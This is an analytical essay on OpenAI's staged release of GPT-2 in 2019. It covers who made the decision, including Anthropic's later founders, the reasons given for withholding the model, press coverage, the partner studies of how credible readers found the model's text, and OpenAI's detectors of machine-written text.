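# OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 and what it shows about how Anthropic's founders handle releases

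## GPT-2, OpenAI in 2019 and the people who chose the release

GPT-2 is a language model that continues whatever text a user types into it. The AI lab OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019, published a small version the same day and withheld the full model for fear of misuse. Three larger versions followed over the next nine months, ending with the full model. Three of the seven people who signed the announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The release is therefore early evidence of how Anthropic's founders treat a model they think may be dangerous. One can only infer what the same people would have done with the models OpenAI released after they left, especially ChatGPT, but the GPT-2 release bears on that question too.

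### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. To produce an article, a program picks one of the likelier words at random, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. During training, the model predicts the next word of a real document, and the training program adjusts the model according to how far off the prediction was. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to the blog post that announced the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). To get pages of decent quality without reading them all, the researchers used only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to, with links that had earned at least three points from other users.

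The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts and that determine the model's predictions. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model, GPT, and the researchers had enlarged the training text by a similar factor. Shevlane, in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, puts the older model at 117 million parameters and BERT, which Google researchers had released in 2018, at 345 million. All three models used much the same method, and GPT-2 differed mainly in being bigger.

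Making the model larger improved more than its next-word predictions. GPT-2 could answer some questions about a passage, summarise it or translate it, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks and it did much worse than specialised systems. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7 per cent. The previous record was 63.7 per cent, and humans score above 92 per cent.

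GPT-2's prose was the new capability that mattered for the release. OpenAI's staff prompted the model with two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. It continued with a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who finds a small valley with what looks like a natural fountain. It also gave the unicorns four horns. The sample fairly represents the system, which had learned what sort of name a scientist in the Andes might have but couldn't reliably describe a unicorn.

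OpenAI's staff chose their published samples by hand, as they acknowledged in a footnote. They estimated that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on subjects common on the web, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*, and did much worse on technical or obscure ones. It repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI let a few journalists try the tool, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) described much of the output as "superficially coherent gibberish" or text that looked copied from news sites, but some of it as remarkably realistic. A fifty per cent failure rate matters less for some uses than others, since a person who wants one convincing fake article can discard the failed attempts.

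### Weights, and three ways to release them

A model's weights are the values its parameters have at the end of training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further on one kind of text, so releasing the weights amounts to releasing the model. A laboratory that has published them cannot get them back.

A developer usually releases a model in one of three ways. With open weights, it puts the weights online for anyone to download. With API access (an API is an interface through which one program calls another), the model stays on the developer's own computers. Users send text and get text back, and the developer can monitor their use, limit it or cut them off. In a restricted release, the developer gives the finished model only to organisations it has selected. Each step away from open weights gives the developer more control and makes its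 claims harder for outsiders to check, since researchers need the weights to look inside a model.

In 2019 academic researchers took openness for granted. They published the code and often the trained model along with the paper, so that others could verify the result and build on it. Shevlane points out that this made good scientific sense, because the most exact description of a model is the model itself. Companies already sold API access to services such as image recognition, but OpenAI didn't launch its first commercial API until 2020.

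OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the release, gives them as 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though in February the company had put the smallest at 117 million. OpenAI released the smallest model with open weights. At first it used none of the three forms of release for the largest, apart from the journalists' trials. Withholding a model this way was normal for a software company, but it broke with the research field's custom, and OpenAI's name suggested openness.

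### The seven authors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever. According to Seabrook's New Yorker article *The Next Word* (2019), they meant to compete with private companies while releasing their discoveries as open source, so long as that was safe. In March 2019, a month after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI became a limited partnership to attract investors.

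Among the signatories of the announcement, Alec Radford had developed the original GPT, and Jeffrey Wu was a researcher who would later work on training language models from human feedback. Both descriptions come from OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, a 2020 press statement. Sutskever was chief scientist, Dario Amodei was director of research, and Clark was policy director. Miles Brundage had recently come from Oxford to work on policy. The remaining signatory was Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, whose first name OpenAI misspelled in the list.

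Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021, according to Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, which also names Daniela Amodei and Clark as co-founders. Radford, Wu, Brundage and Sutskever stayed at OpenAI.

OpenAI did not state who had contributed what to the announcement, so the evidence of who led is fragmentary. Clark defended the decision to the press on the day. Dario Amodei explained it to Seabrook some months later, when the full model was still unreleased. After February the policy staff ran the release. Brundage is the first listed author of the update that OpenAI added to the announcement in May, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) credits the policy team with the report that accompanied the August model. Clark is an author of both the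 May update and the final report in November, while neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei is an author of either. The evidence from 2019 is thus strongest for Clark, whose involvement is documented throughout, decent for Dario Amodei, and thin for Daniela Amodei, for whom it consists of a signature.

Authorship of a blog post is also an imperfect guide to who made the final decision. The seven people who wrote the post thanked Brockman, then chief technology officer, for comments on drafts, and they didn't mention Altman. A senior member of OpenAI, given the pseudonym Cameron, described to Shevlane a process with no obvious single decision-maker. Cameron said that almost all release decisions at the company stemmed from "a load of people in the organisation playing with something" that it had developed. With GPT-2, staff tried the model, showed one another samples and grew worried.

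The statements that describe Dario Amodei as the leader came later and concern building the model. When he left, OpenAI (2020) credited him with "collaborating with the team to build GPT-2 and GPT-3" and with setting the direction of research jointly with Sutskever. In the biography on his own website, Amodei goes further and says he "led the development" of such models. Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, has since reported that he was a key figure behind both models and tried to minimize Brockman's influence over the work, according to a summary in The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were bitter rivals, and people on both sides had reasons to remember 2019 in a flattering way. Still, the accounts agree that Amodei was central to making GPT-2, and OpenAI had little motive to inflate a departing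 employee's role. None of this establishes that he was decisive in withholding the model. As a director of research who signed the announcement, he very probably had a large say, but that is an inference from his position.

### Two texts from 2018

People's writing from before they had a model to release is in some ways better evidence of their views, because no product or reputation yet depended on what they said. In February 2018, a year before the GPT-2 announcement, 26 authors from universities, think tanks and companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. Three of them later became GPT-2 authors. Brundage, still at Oxford, was listed first, Clark third and Dario Amodei last. In many scientific papers the last place goes to the senior researcher who supervised the work, but a note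 in this report explains that the authors are listed in order of contribution. The report is therefore good evidence of what Brundage and Clark believed. It shows that Dario Amodei agreed in broad outline, though perhaps not on every point, since the authors mention many remaining disagreements among themselves.

Brundage and colleagues wrote that openness was the norm in machine learning and clearly helped research, but that it also put better tools into the hands of malicious people. They asked whether researchers might therefore "abstain from or merely delay publishing" some findings. Computer security experts already did something similar, keeping quiet about a flaw until the software's maker had fixed it. Brundage and colleagues also suggested studying several arrangements. Researchers could assess the risks of a result before publishing it. A central provider could sell the use of a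 system while keeping the technical details to itself, an arrangement now called API access. Or researchers could share some results only with people and organisations that met set criteria for security and ethics, which is close to restricted release.

They did not recommend any of these. They doubted that limits on the spread of code would be enough, because a well-funded group could steal it. They also warned against citing misuse as an excuse for withholding work when the real motive was competition, and asked anyone who did hold something back to explain why in public. A year later, critics could judge three of the report's authors by that last request. One of the report's authors, a member of OpenAI, told Shevlane that "for things like publication norms, talk is cheap" and that doing something about them was harder. Publication norms are researchers' shared expectations about what to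 publish, when and in what form. GPT-2 gave OpenAI a chance to act on them.

The other text is the Charter, which OpenAI adopted soon after the report. It briefly states how the company would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote there that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it quoted this sentence and suggested that its release decision might be an early instance of it. The Charter has no named authors, and OpenAI presented it as a strategy refined over two years with feedback from many people. Less openness was thus company policy before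 GPT-2 existed, which is evidence against seeing the staged release as the work of a cautious faction that later left.

The two documents address different dangers. Brundage and colleagues dealt with people who use AI to do harm, and explicitly excluded a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing groups. In the Charter, OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A laboratory can therefore hold a model back because people could misuse it or because its release would push rivals to hurry. OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for the staged release of GPT-2. Someone concerned about a race would withhold even a harmless model if its release was bound to start one, whereas concern about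 misuse alone would give no reason to withhold it.

Of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, three left to found Anthropic and four stayed at OpenAI, which went on to release ChatGPT. What all seven did together cannot explain why they later parted. A joint signature is also weaker evidence about each signer than a decision taken alone, because a colleague who cared little either way would probably have signed too. Clark, at least, meant the release to set a precedent. He told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was producing them. But a precedent that someone sets as an employee of a lab with nothing to sell may not bind the same person at the head of a company with investors and competitors.

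## The decision of February 2019 to withhold the full model

OpenAI's staff had worried about GPT-2 for months before they announced it. According to Vincent (2019), in *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders*, they knew they had found something important when the model wrote a convincing essay on a topic they disagreed with. Cameron, the pseudonymous senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane interviewed, recalled that during 2018 staff were telling people they had "deep fakes for text" and asking whether they should worry. Some people told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he generated fake news in an airport about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted the results for his colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and they grew more alarmed.

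We can learn something from that about the quality of the prose, but very little about what anyone would do with it. Cameron also gave two motives unrelated to the samples, a wish to set an example and a concern with what Google was doing. In late January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that people were about to start talking about machine-written articles anyway, and that Google would not try an unusual kind of release. "We should try and frame this," he remembered thinking. OpenAI announced GPT-2 sixteen days after Google's post. Cameron gave this account in about 2020, when he knew how the release had gone, so he may have remembered the events as tidier than they were.

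### What OpenAI published and what it kept

On 14 February OpenAI published a technical paper, a selection of samples, the weights of the smallest of the four models, and the sampling code, which turns the model's predictions into text. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the dataset of web pages and the training code. Anyone could run the smallest model at home and read how the full model worked, but to reproduce the full model they would have to collect the web pages again, write a training program and pay for the computing.

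OpenAI released the small model under a standard open-source licence, with an added request that people use GPT-2 "responsibly" and label its output as machine-written. Shevlane doubts that a court would enforce this request and knows of no attempt by OpenAI to enforce it. In practice, OpenAI restricted the use of GPT-2 only through what it withheld.

### The argument for withholding

OpenAI's first argument was that a program that writes passable prose on demand makes fake text, and so disinformation campaigns, cheaper to produce, especially when combined with faked images, audio and video. It named four misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of other people online, automated abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). It added that there might be others it couldn't yet anticipate. Brundage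 made the point about cost more sharply in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from the day of the announcement, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He was impressed that GPT-2 produced coherent text "at a superhuman rate and scale", and he noted that a trained system is easy to copy.

The evidence for the four misuses was uneven, and fake news had the most. The samples included invented news stories, and when MIT Technology Review tried the tool, GPT-2 produced a report that Russia had declared war after Donald Trump accidentally fired a missile. For faked posts, OpenAI had a partial demonstration. Its researchers could fine-tune GPT-2 on Amazon reviews (train it further on that kind of text) and then request a review by star rating and product category. In February they presented this as an example of how closely a user could steer the model, and they did not list it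 among their proofs of concept for misuse until May. On abuse, Colgrass (2019) reported in *This Technology Is Too Good—and Scary—to Be Released* that GPT-2 had continued an antisemitic opening in the same vein. OpenAI described no experiment on impersonation or phishing.

Even in the better-supported cases, the samples showed only that the model could write a fake article. The argument also needed evidence that readers would believe the article and that a propagandist would save money by using a program whose output someone has to sort through by hand. OpenAI reported no test of either in February. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review, "You don't need AI to create fake news." He accepted that the model could do it but denied that this made much difference. OpenAI's answer would be Brundage's point about scale, but nobody had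 yet measured whether a lack of scale was holding propagandists back. Later that year, outside partners quantified some of the threats, which MIT Technology Review described as having been "only previously speculative".

Clark said people could use the technology for disinformation or propaganda once it matured, adding, "I'd give it one or two years". That is a reason to prepare, but a weaker reason to withhold this particular model. He also acknowledged how little OpenAI knew. BetaNews' *OpenAI's 'deepfakes for text', GPT2, may be too dangerous to be released* quotes him as saying that one has to prod such a model to find out what it can do, and that many people outside the company were better at thinking up malicious uses. This supports caution, but it also counts against withholding the model, because most of those people could not then test it. In 2020, while still at OpenAI, Clark conceded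 part of the point. He said in *Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, a podcast interview by the machine-learning company Weights & Biases, that he would still release the model in stages but would do more of the research on bias and misuse beforehand.

Dario Amodei gave Seabrook a broader reason later in 2019. He said that a piece of writing had until then been like "a certificate that a human was involved", but no longer was. This worry concerns the trust readers place in all writing, so it doesn't depend on any particular malicious person. OpenAI had come close to saying this in February, when it wrote that the public would need to become more sceptical of text online. I think the argument for withholding the weights on these grounds is weaker than it seems, because writing stops being a certificate once people know that a machine can produce it, and OpenAI had just told them that. Delay could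 only reduce the amount of machine-written text in circulation for a while.

OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce its results and publish the model themselves. It claimed only that its strategy "limits the initial set of organizations" who might do so and gives the AI community more time to discuss the implications. That modest claim is true as far as it goes. Shevlane puts the cost of the computing at between 25,000 and 50,000 dollars, and the web pages were public. This would be too expensive for a teenager and most small-time fraudsters, but not for a government's propaganda agency, and OpenAI had described political actors of roughly that kind as already at work online. The organisations most likely to rebuild GPT-2 first were other laboratories and universities. OpenAI announced no agreement with any of them, so the length of the delay depended partly on what they chose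 to do.

OpenAI called the release an "experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for publishing a software flaw only after the software's maker has fixed it. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had borrowed the term without the commitment that goes with it, since it gave no date or plan for releasing the full model. I would add that no one could fix readers' willingness to believe what they read the way a software maker can fix a flaw. OpenAI suggested that people could use the time to develop countermeasures, and that governments could do more to track the spread of AI and its effects on society. But it promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months. In May it announced a plan to release progressively larger models.

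Finally, OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". This need not be an admission that the case was weak. Uncertainty can itself be a reason to wait, because a laboratory can publish weights later but can't take them back once it has. OpenAI did not make this argument explicitly in February, although it is better than most of those it did make. The argument holds only if waiting does little harm, and the delay hindered researchers who wanted to study the model. OpenAI also called the decision an experiment but did not say what result would show that it had been a mistake.

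### A practice case for stronger systems

OpenAI said it also hoped its decision would serve as a "case study for more nuanced discussions" about releasing models and code, and noted that biotechnology and cybersecurity had long had such debates. It expected the safety concerns behind the decision to grow over time.

Cameron, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane in an interview that OpenAI withheld the model both because of possible misuse and as "a symbolic thing". He said that if the field didn't start changing its publication norms now, "when it will seem like a big joke", it wouldn't be ready to change them in five years, when it mattered. He also said they had expected the reception to be awful. Robin (a pseudonym), a member of the policy team, also spoke of "some symbolism".

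Brundage's comments on the day agree with this, and they matter because he made them before the reaction came in. He told 80,000 Hours that other researchers had withheld models and code before, but that OpenAI was doing so explicitly because of misuse and explaining its decision in public, to start a debate and try to establish a norm among AI labs. His colleague Amanda Askell stressed honesty in the same interview. She said OpenAI was telling people that it didn't feel comfortable releasing the model, and why, so that those who disagreed could at least see how it had decided.

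Clark told MIT Technology Review in August that the field would need historical examples, and that if none existed, "then you have to generate [your own] evidence". In 2020 he described the aim as taking "a problem that we actually don't get to get wrong in the future" and bringing it forward to a time when people could try several kinds of release and learn from the poor ones. He expected that in five to seven years the field would need standard ways of handling such capabilities. He also admitted that he and his colleagues had been thinking about later versions of the technology than the one they had.

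To justify withholding GPT-2 because of misuse, OpenAI needed the model to be dangerous, but for practice it needed only a model that people might plausibly think dangerous. A fairly harmless one would be better, since mistakes would do little damage. The decision is therefore easier to defend as practice, because that defense doesn't depend on strong evidence of harm.

It also makes the decision harder to learn from. We can't tell from GPT-2 how dangerous a model had to look before Clark or the Amodeis would hold it back, because they had a reason to withhold GPT-2 even if they thought the danger was slight. The episode does show that Clark, at least, was willing to put up with ridicule for a norm he thought the field would need later. The evidence on this point is weaker for Dario Amodei. He signed an announcement that gave both reasons, but the explanation he gave Seabrook was about the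 model.

### The press, and "too dangerous to release"

Withholding the full model was a practice run, and by announcing it through the newspapers OpenAI risked the public mistaking it for a response to a real danger. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI emailed a full briefing to selected journalists, who agreed not to publish before a set time. Such embargoes are routine, and this one is why so many stories appeared at once on 14 February. Some reporters also got to use the model. The Guardian's reporter gave it the first line of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and got a plausible continuation.

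Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model while no researchers he knew of had. The complaint was fair, though OpenAI had consulted some outside experts. It thanked several for comments on drafts of the announcement, including the law professor Ryan Calo. Stanford CIS's *This AI is so good at writing* records that Calo then defended the decision in the press. OpenAI did not say that any of these experts had tested the model.

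Clark explained the press campaign to 80,000 Hours by comparing OpenAI to a company that had built a lawn mower and knew it sometimes dripped oil on the grass. Most manufacturers would not lead their press strategy with "we've made a slightly leaky mower", but OpenAI more or less had. Clark knew that journalists thought the harmful side of AI got too little coverage. He hypothesized that if OpenAI offered them that story and someone to interview about it, a better discussion might follow.

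OpenAI did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" in its announcement. The earliest use of the phrase I can date is in a Guardian headline from the same day, which ended with "say creators" and is reproduced in Slashdot's *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*. Another outlet may have used it minutes earlier, since the embargo lifted for everyone at the same time. The next day, Cockburn (2019) dropped the "may be" in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, writing in the Independent that the software "is too dangerous to make public, its creators say". The headline of Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* went on to call the generator "Too Dangerous to Release" and also attributed the claim to OpenAI.

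OpenAI's staff made narrower claims to reporters. Clark gave his estimate of one or two years. David Luan, the vice-president of engineering, told Wired that someone with malicious intent could use the system to "generate high-quality fake news", according to The Week's *What makes OpenAI's text robot 'malicious'?*. The Next Web reported that OpenAI later said it had been uncertain whether the model was safe, but had never meant journalists to think it knew the model to be dangerous. OpenAI also said it was more concerned about text generators in general.

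The distinction is real, but I don't think it excuses OpenAI. A company that withholds a model over "concerns about malicious applications", and briefs the press on those concerns, should expect headline writers to shorten this to "too dangerous". The shortened version correctly conveys that OpenAI withheld the model, but it overstates how confident the company was about the danger. It also remained in use. The researcher Delip Rao complained to the Verge that people had "casually thrown out" the words without much thought or experimentation, and he blamed OpenAI for not spending enough time proving the danger. Gizmodo Australia was still quoting his complaint in November, when OpenAI released the full model.

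### Competition between developers

OpenAI publicised the capability at once but slowed access to the weights. From 14 February, other laboratories knew that a larger model of a familiar design, trained on more web pages, could write a coherent page of prose, and they had a paper explaining how. OpenAI ended its explanation of the release strategy by advertising jobs working on language models.

Announcing GPT-2 while withholding the full model makes sense if the worry is misuse, because a fraudster needs the model itself and the public needs to know that it exists. If the worry is a race, the approach is nearly backwards. Rivals speed up when they learn that a method works, and a laboratory with good engineers can build its own model without anyone else's weights.

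OpenAI did not include competition between developers among its stated reasons for withholding the full model. The closest it came was hoping to limit which organisations would reproduce the model first, but that concerned who might publish a copy, not how fast laboratories were moving. OpenAI wrote that nobody could control work in this area "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole", and it did not propose such a slowdown. It quoted the Charter's sentence about safety and security but left out the passage about a competitive race. The participants in the 80,000 Hours interview discussed arms races between laboratories, but the reasons they gave for withholding GPT-2 were misuse and the need for a norm.

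Some of them may have worried privately about setting off a race. But in the only account from inside OpenAI that mentions a rival, Cameron and his colleagues saw that Google was close to the same capability and took that as a reason to speak first.

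## The staged release from May to November 2019

OpenAI had trained all four sizes of GPT-2 by the time it announced the model in February 2019, and it withheld the three larger ones only because of its own policy, which at first had no end date. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI changed the policy to a "staged release", which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". After each step, people would have time to study the new model, discuss its implications for society and observe the effects of its release. Solaiman and colleagues date the four steps as follows.

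| Month (2019) | Parameters | Figure in early posts | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, samples, sampling code |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Outputs from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of OpenAI's report, a template agreement for sharing models |
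| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

OpenAI's early and later posts give different parameter counts for the same models. In the notes to its *gpt-2* code repository, the company said it had made an error in the original counts.

*Staged release*, a later forum post, points out that the term has grown vaguer since. For GPT-2 it meant publishing the weights of weaker versions first and looking for problems before releasing stronger ones. This works only if the developer can learn something about a larger model from experience with a smaller one. The developer can learn whether fraudsters are interested in such models at all. But the larger versions of GPT-2 were better at staying coherent, which a fraudster would want, so a lack of interest in the smallest model is weak evidence about interest in the largest.

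### What OpenAI weighed in May

OpenAI named seven factors behind its decision to release the 355-million-parameter model. Two were how easily different users could generate coherent text with each size of model, and how much of the work a human still had to do. A third was how likely others were to replicate and publish the model, and how soon. A fourth was how people were already using GPT-2, along with what experts inferred about uses that nobody could observe. The other three were proofs of concept (such as OpenAI's own product-review generator), the demand for beneficial uses, and the views of experts and people with a stake in the decision.

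OpenAI concluded that the model was riskier than the one it had released in February but much less risky than the full version, and that many others could already train something similar. It didn't weight the factors or set thresholds for them, and it admitted that it was still unsure about some of them. An outsider can't tell from the list what combination of findings would have led OpenAI to withhold the model.

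Some of the factors also tend to favour release more over time. Replication gets easier as computing gets cheaper and more people learn the method, and demand grows as people build things with the model. By the autumn, developers had used GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar, write poetry and run chatbots, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that this variety gave them confidence in releasing larger models. The variety did show demand, but people had built these things without the full model, so much of the benefit evidently didn't depend on it.

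### Partnership-based sharing

OpenAI's other mechanism, partnership-based sharing, gave it direct evidence about the models it was still withholding. In this arrangement, a developer gives chosen outside researchers an unreleased model to study under a legal agreement. Some of OpenAI's partners received the model itself, and others received a secure interface for generating text with it.

OpenAI had four partners. Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to disinformation written by a language model. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might misuse GPT-2. The University of Oregon was developing "bias probes", inputs that bring out a model's tendency to produce certain kinds of output, such as racial stereotypes. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether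 statistical methods could still detect text from versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on a specialised subject, and whether a detector for one language model would work on another. OpenAI's final report has an appendix of results from Cornell and another from Middlebury, but none from Oregon or Texas.

The agreement allowed a partner to use the model only for research that OpenAI had approved, and barred the partner from passing it on or making money from it. The partner had to report on its progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. These terms may explain why Solaiman and colleagues describe the negotiations as extensive.

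The right to refuse publication is awkward in a study of whether a model is safe, because a safety review might hold up a finding that GPT-2 was dangerous. There is no sign that OpenAI used the right this way, and it printed Middlebury's unwelcome results in its own report. Still, the partners were not fully independent. Researchers from both Cornell and Middlebury co-wrote that report, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI co-wrote the Cornell journal paper. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) discloses his employment and the non-disclosure agreement that came with early access. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor who led the work, paid for it from her own research funds.

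### Did readers believe it?

In February OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 could write a fake article, but not that anyone would believe it. In the summer of 2019, Kreps and Miles McCain, the founder of the advocacy group Politiwatch, tested whether people would. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times story about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They recruited about 500 people for each size of model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read either the original story or one of GPT-2's versions and rated its credibility.

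Kreps and McCain picked the versions by hand to imitate a propagandist with good English and some time to spare. They generated about twenty stories with each model, discarded those with bad grammar, wrong facts or sudden changes of subject, and kept the best few. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, one reject moved from "Kimi Jong Un" to a long passage about a green Easter cake.

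About 66 per cent of readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible. The figure was around 75 per cent for the two larger models, statistically similar to that for the real article, and one story from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than the original. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group had judged GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for the Times. These figures are for GPT-2 with a competent editor, so they are little evidence of how credible readers would find a spammer's unedited output.

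In mid-October Kreps and McCain ran a second study without the editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same Times article. A short program removed advertisements, invitations to subscribe and unfinished final sentences, but it rejected no stories. About 200 people per model then each read a different story and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to a credibility score between 1 and 10.

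The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A score of 6.91 corresponds to just under 3 per question on the original scale, where 3 means "somewhat". All the stories in this study came from GPT-2, so it has no score for a genuine article for comparison.

In the participants' comments, one person noted that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others spotted errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but nobody who commented suspected that a machine had written the story.

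OpenAI wrote that the scores made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", since the increase in credibility seemed low. Roughly doubling the model from 355 to 774 million parameters had added 0.65 points, but doubling it again to 1.5 billion had added only 0.19, which wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI also tested the two largest models for gender, racial and religious bias and found no significant difference between them.

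This reasoning about marginal harm is sound, because once anyone can download the 774-million-parameter model, publishing the full one adds only the harm that the smaller one could not already do. But a study with 200 readers per model can easily miss a real difference, and Kreps and McCain expected the gap to become statistically significant with more readers. They also thought the full model's best stories were better. Nineteen readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, compared with fourteen for the smaller model. That difference of five readers could also be chance, though a propagandist who can choose what to post would care more about the best stories than the average one.

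The result also depends on which model is the baseline. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model, a statistically significant difference. A developer that releases models in small steps, and always compares the next one with the last one it published, may never find a difference large enough to make it stop.

In August OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from Cornell's work. In the post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter model, it wrote that such findings made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

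Neither study tested whether believing a fake story changes anyone's opinions. Kreps and McCain tested this in a separate experiment using real and machine-written news stories about a caravan of migrants, and found that reading them barely affected people's views on immigration. Kreps and colleagues wrote that sounding credible is not the same as being persuasive, at least on the topics they studied. This result is more relevant to the fear of disinformation than the credibility scores are, but it appeared in print a year after the final release, and OpenAI did not cite it in 2019.

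### Propaganda and detection

The least reassuring result came from Middlebury, whose researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four extremist ideologies and found that the model could then produce propaganda broadly consistent with each. OpenAI accepted this finding in November and released the full model anyway. The experiment showed that misuse was feasible, but not that extremists were attempting it or lacked people to write for them. Still, the risk comes specifically from open weights, since the developer can't see who is fine-tuning them.

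Believable propaganda would matter less if platforms could reliably recognise machine-written text. In May, OpenAI published a simple detector that counts the words and word pairs in a text and uses a statistical formula, fitted to known examples, to guess whether GPT-2 wrote it. OpenAI tested it on equal amounts of human and machine-written text, so random guessing would be right half the time.

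The detector's accuracy depended on the size of the model and on how the sampling program picked each word. When the program could pick any word, in proportion to the probability that GPT-2 gave it, the detector was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 74 per cent for the largest. When the program could pick only from the forty most likely words, accuracy rose to 97 and 93 per cent, probably because the missing rare words leave a pattern that is easy to count. By contrast, Solaiman and colleagues cite a study in which human readers found this restricted text harder to spot.

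For the November release, OpenAI built a better detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text but does not generate it. The detector recognised the full model's output with about 95 per cent accuracy. It did worse on short texts, and passed 90 per cent only at around 70 English words, which is longer than most tweets. Some versions trained on text from one sampling method did no better than chance on text from another, although training on a more varied method largely fixed this. An opponent could also make detection harder by altering GPT-2. In an earlier test, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and used the original model to detect the output, and accuracy fell to 76 per cent.

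In August OpenAI had written that a detector in practical use would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. The difference between 95 and 99.9 per cent is very large when most text is genuine. If a website carried one million posts and a program had written 10,000 of them, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the synthetic ones. It would also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human posts, so only 16 per cent of the 59,000 flagged posts would be synthetic. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the detector would flag 10,980 posts, and 91 per cent of them would be synthetic.

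A weaker detector can still be useful if it rarely flags human writing. Middlebury tried one that recognised almost all human writing correctly but caught only a small share of the text from its fine-tuned models. Such a detector is no good for judging a single post, but if it flags even one or two per cent of what a network of accounts publishes, investigators have reason to look more closely. OpenAI also expected platforms to keep relying on metadata that doesn't depend on the quality of the prose, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address.

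No detector came near the standard OpenAI had set, and OpenAI released the full model without waiting for one, arguing that the release would help researchers work on detection. It would, but less than it might seem, because since May researchers had been able to download about 250,000 texts from each of the four models at each of two sampling settings, which is plenty for training a detector. They needed the weights mainly to study other kinds of sampling and fine-tuned versions, and an opponent could use the weights for the same experiments.

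### Watching for misuse

OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little skill, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier was people with moderate programming ability who could build a malicious product, such as a program that posts spam. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", a computer security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers working for a state.

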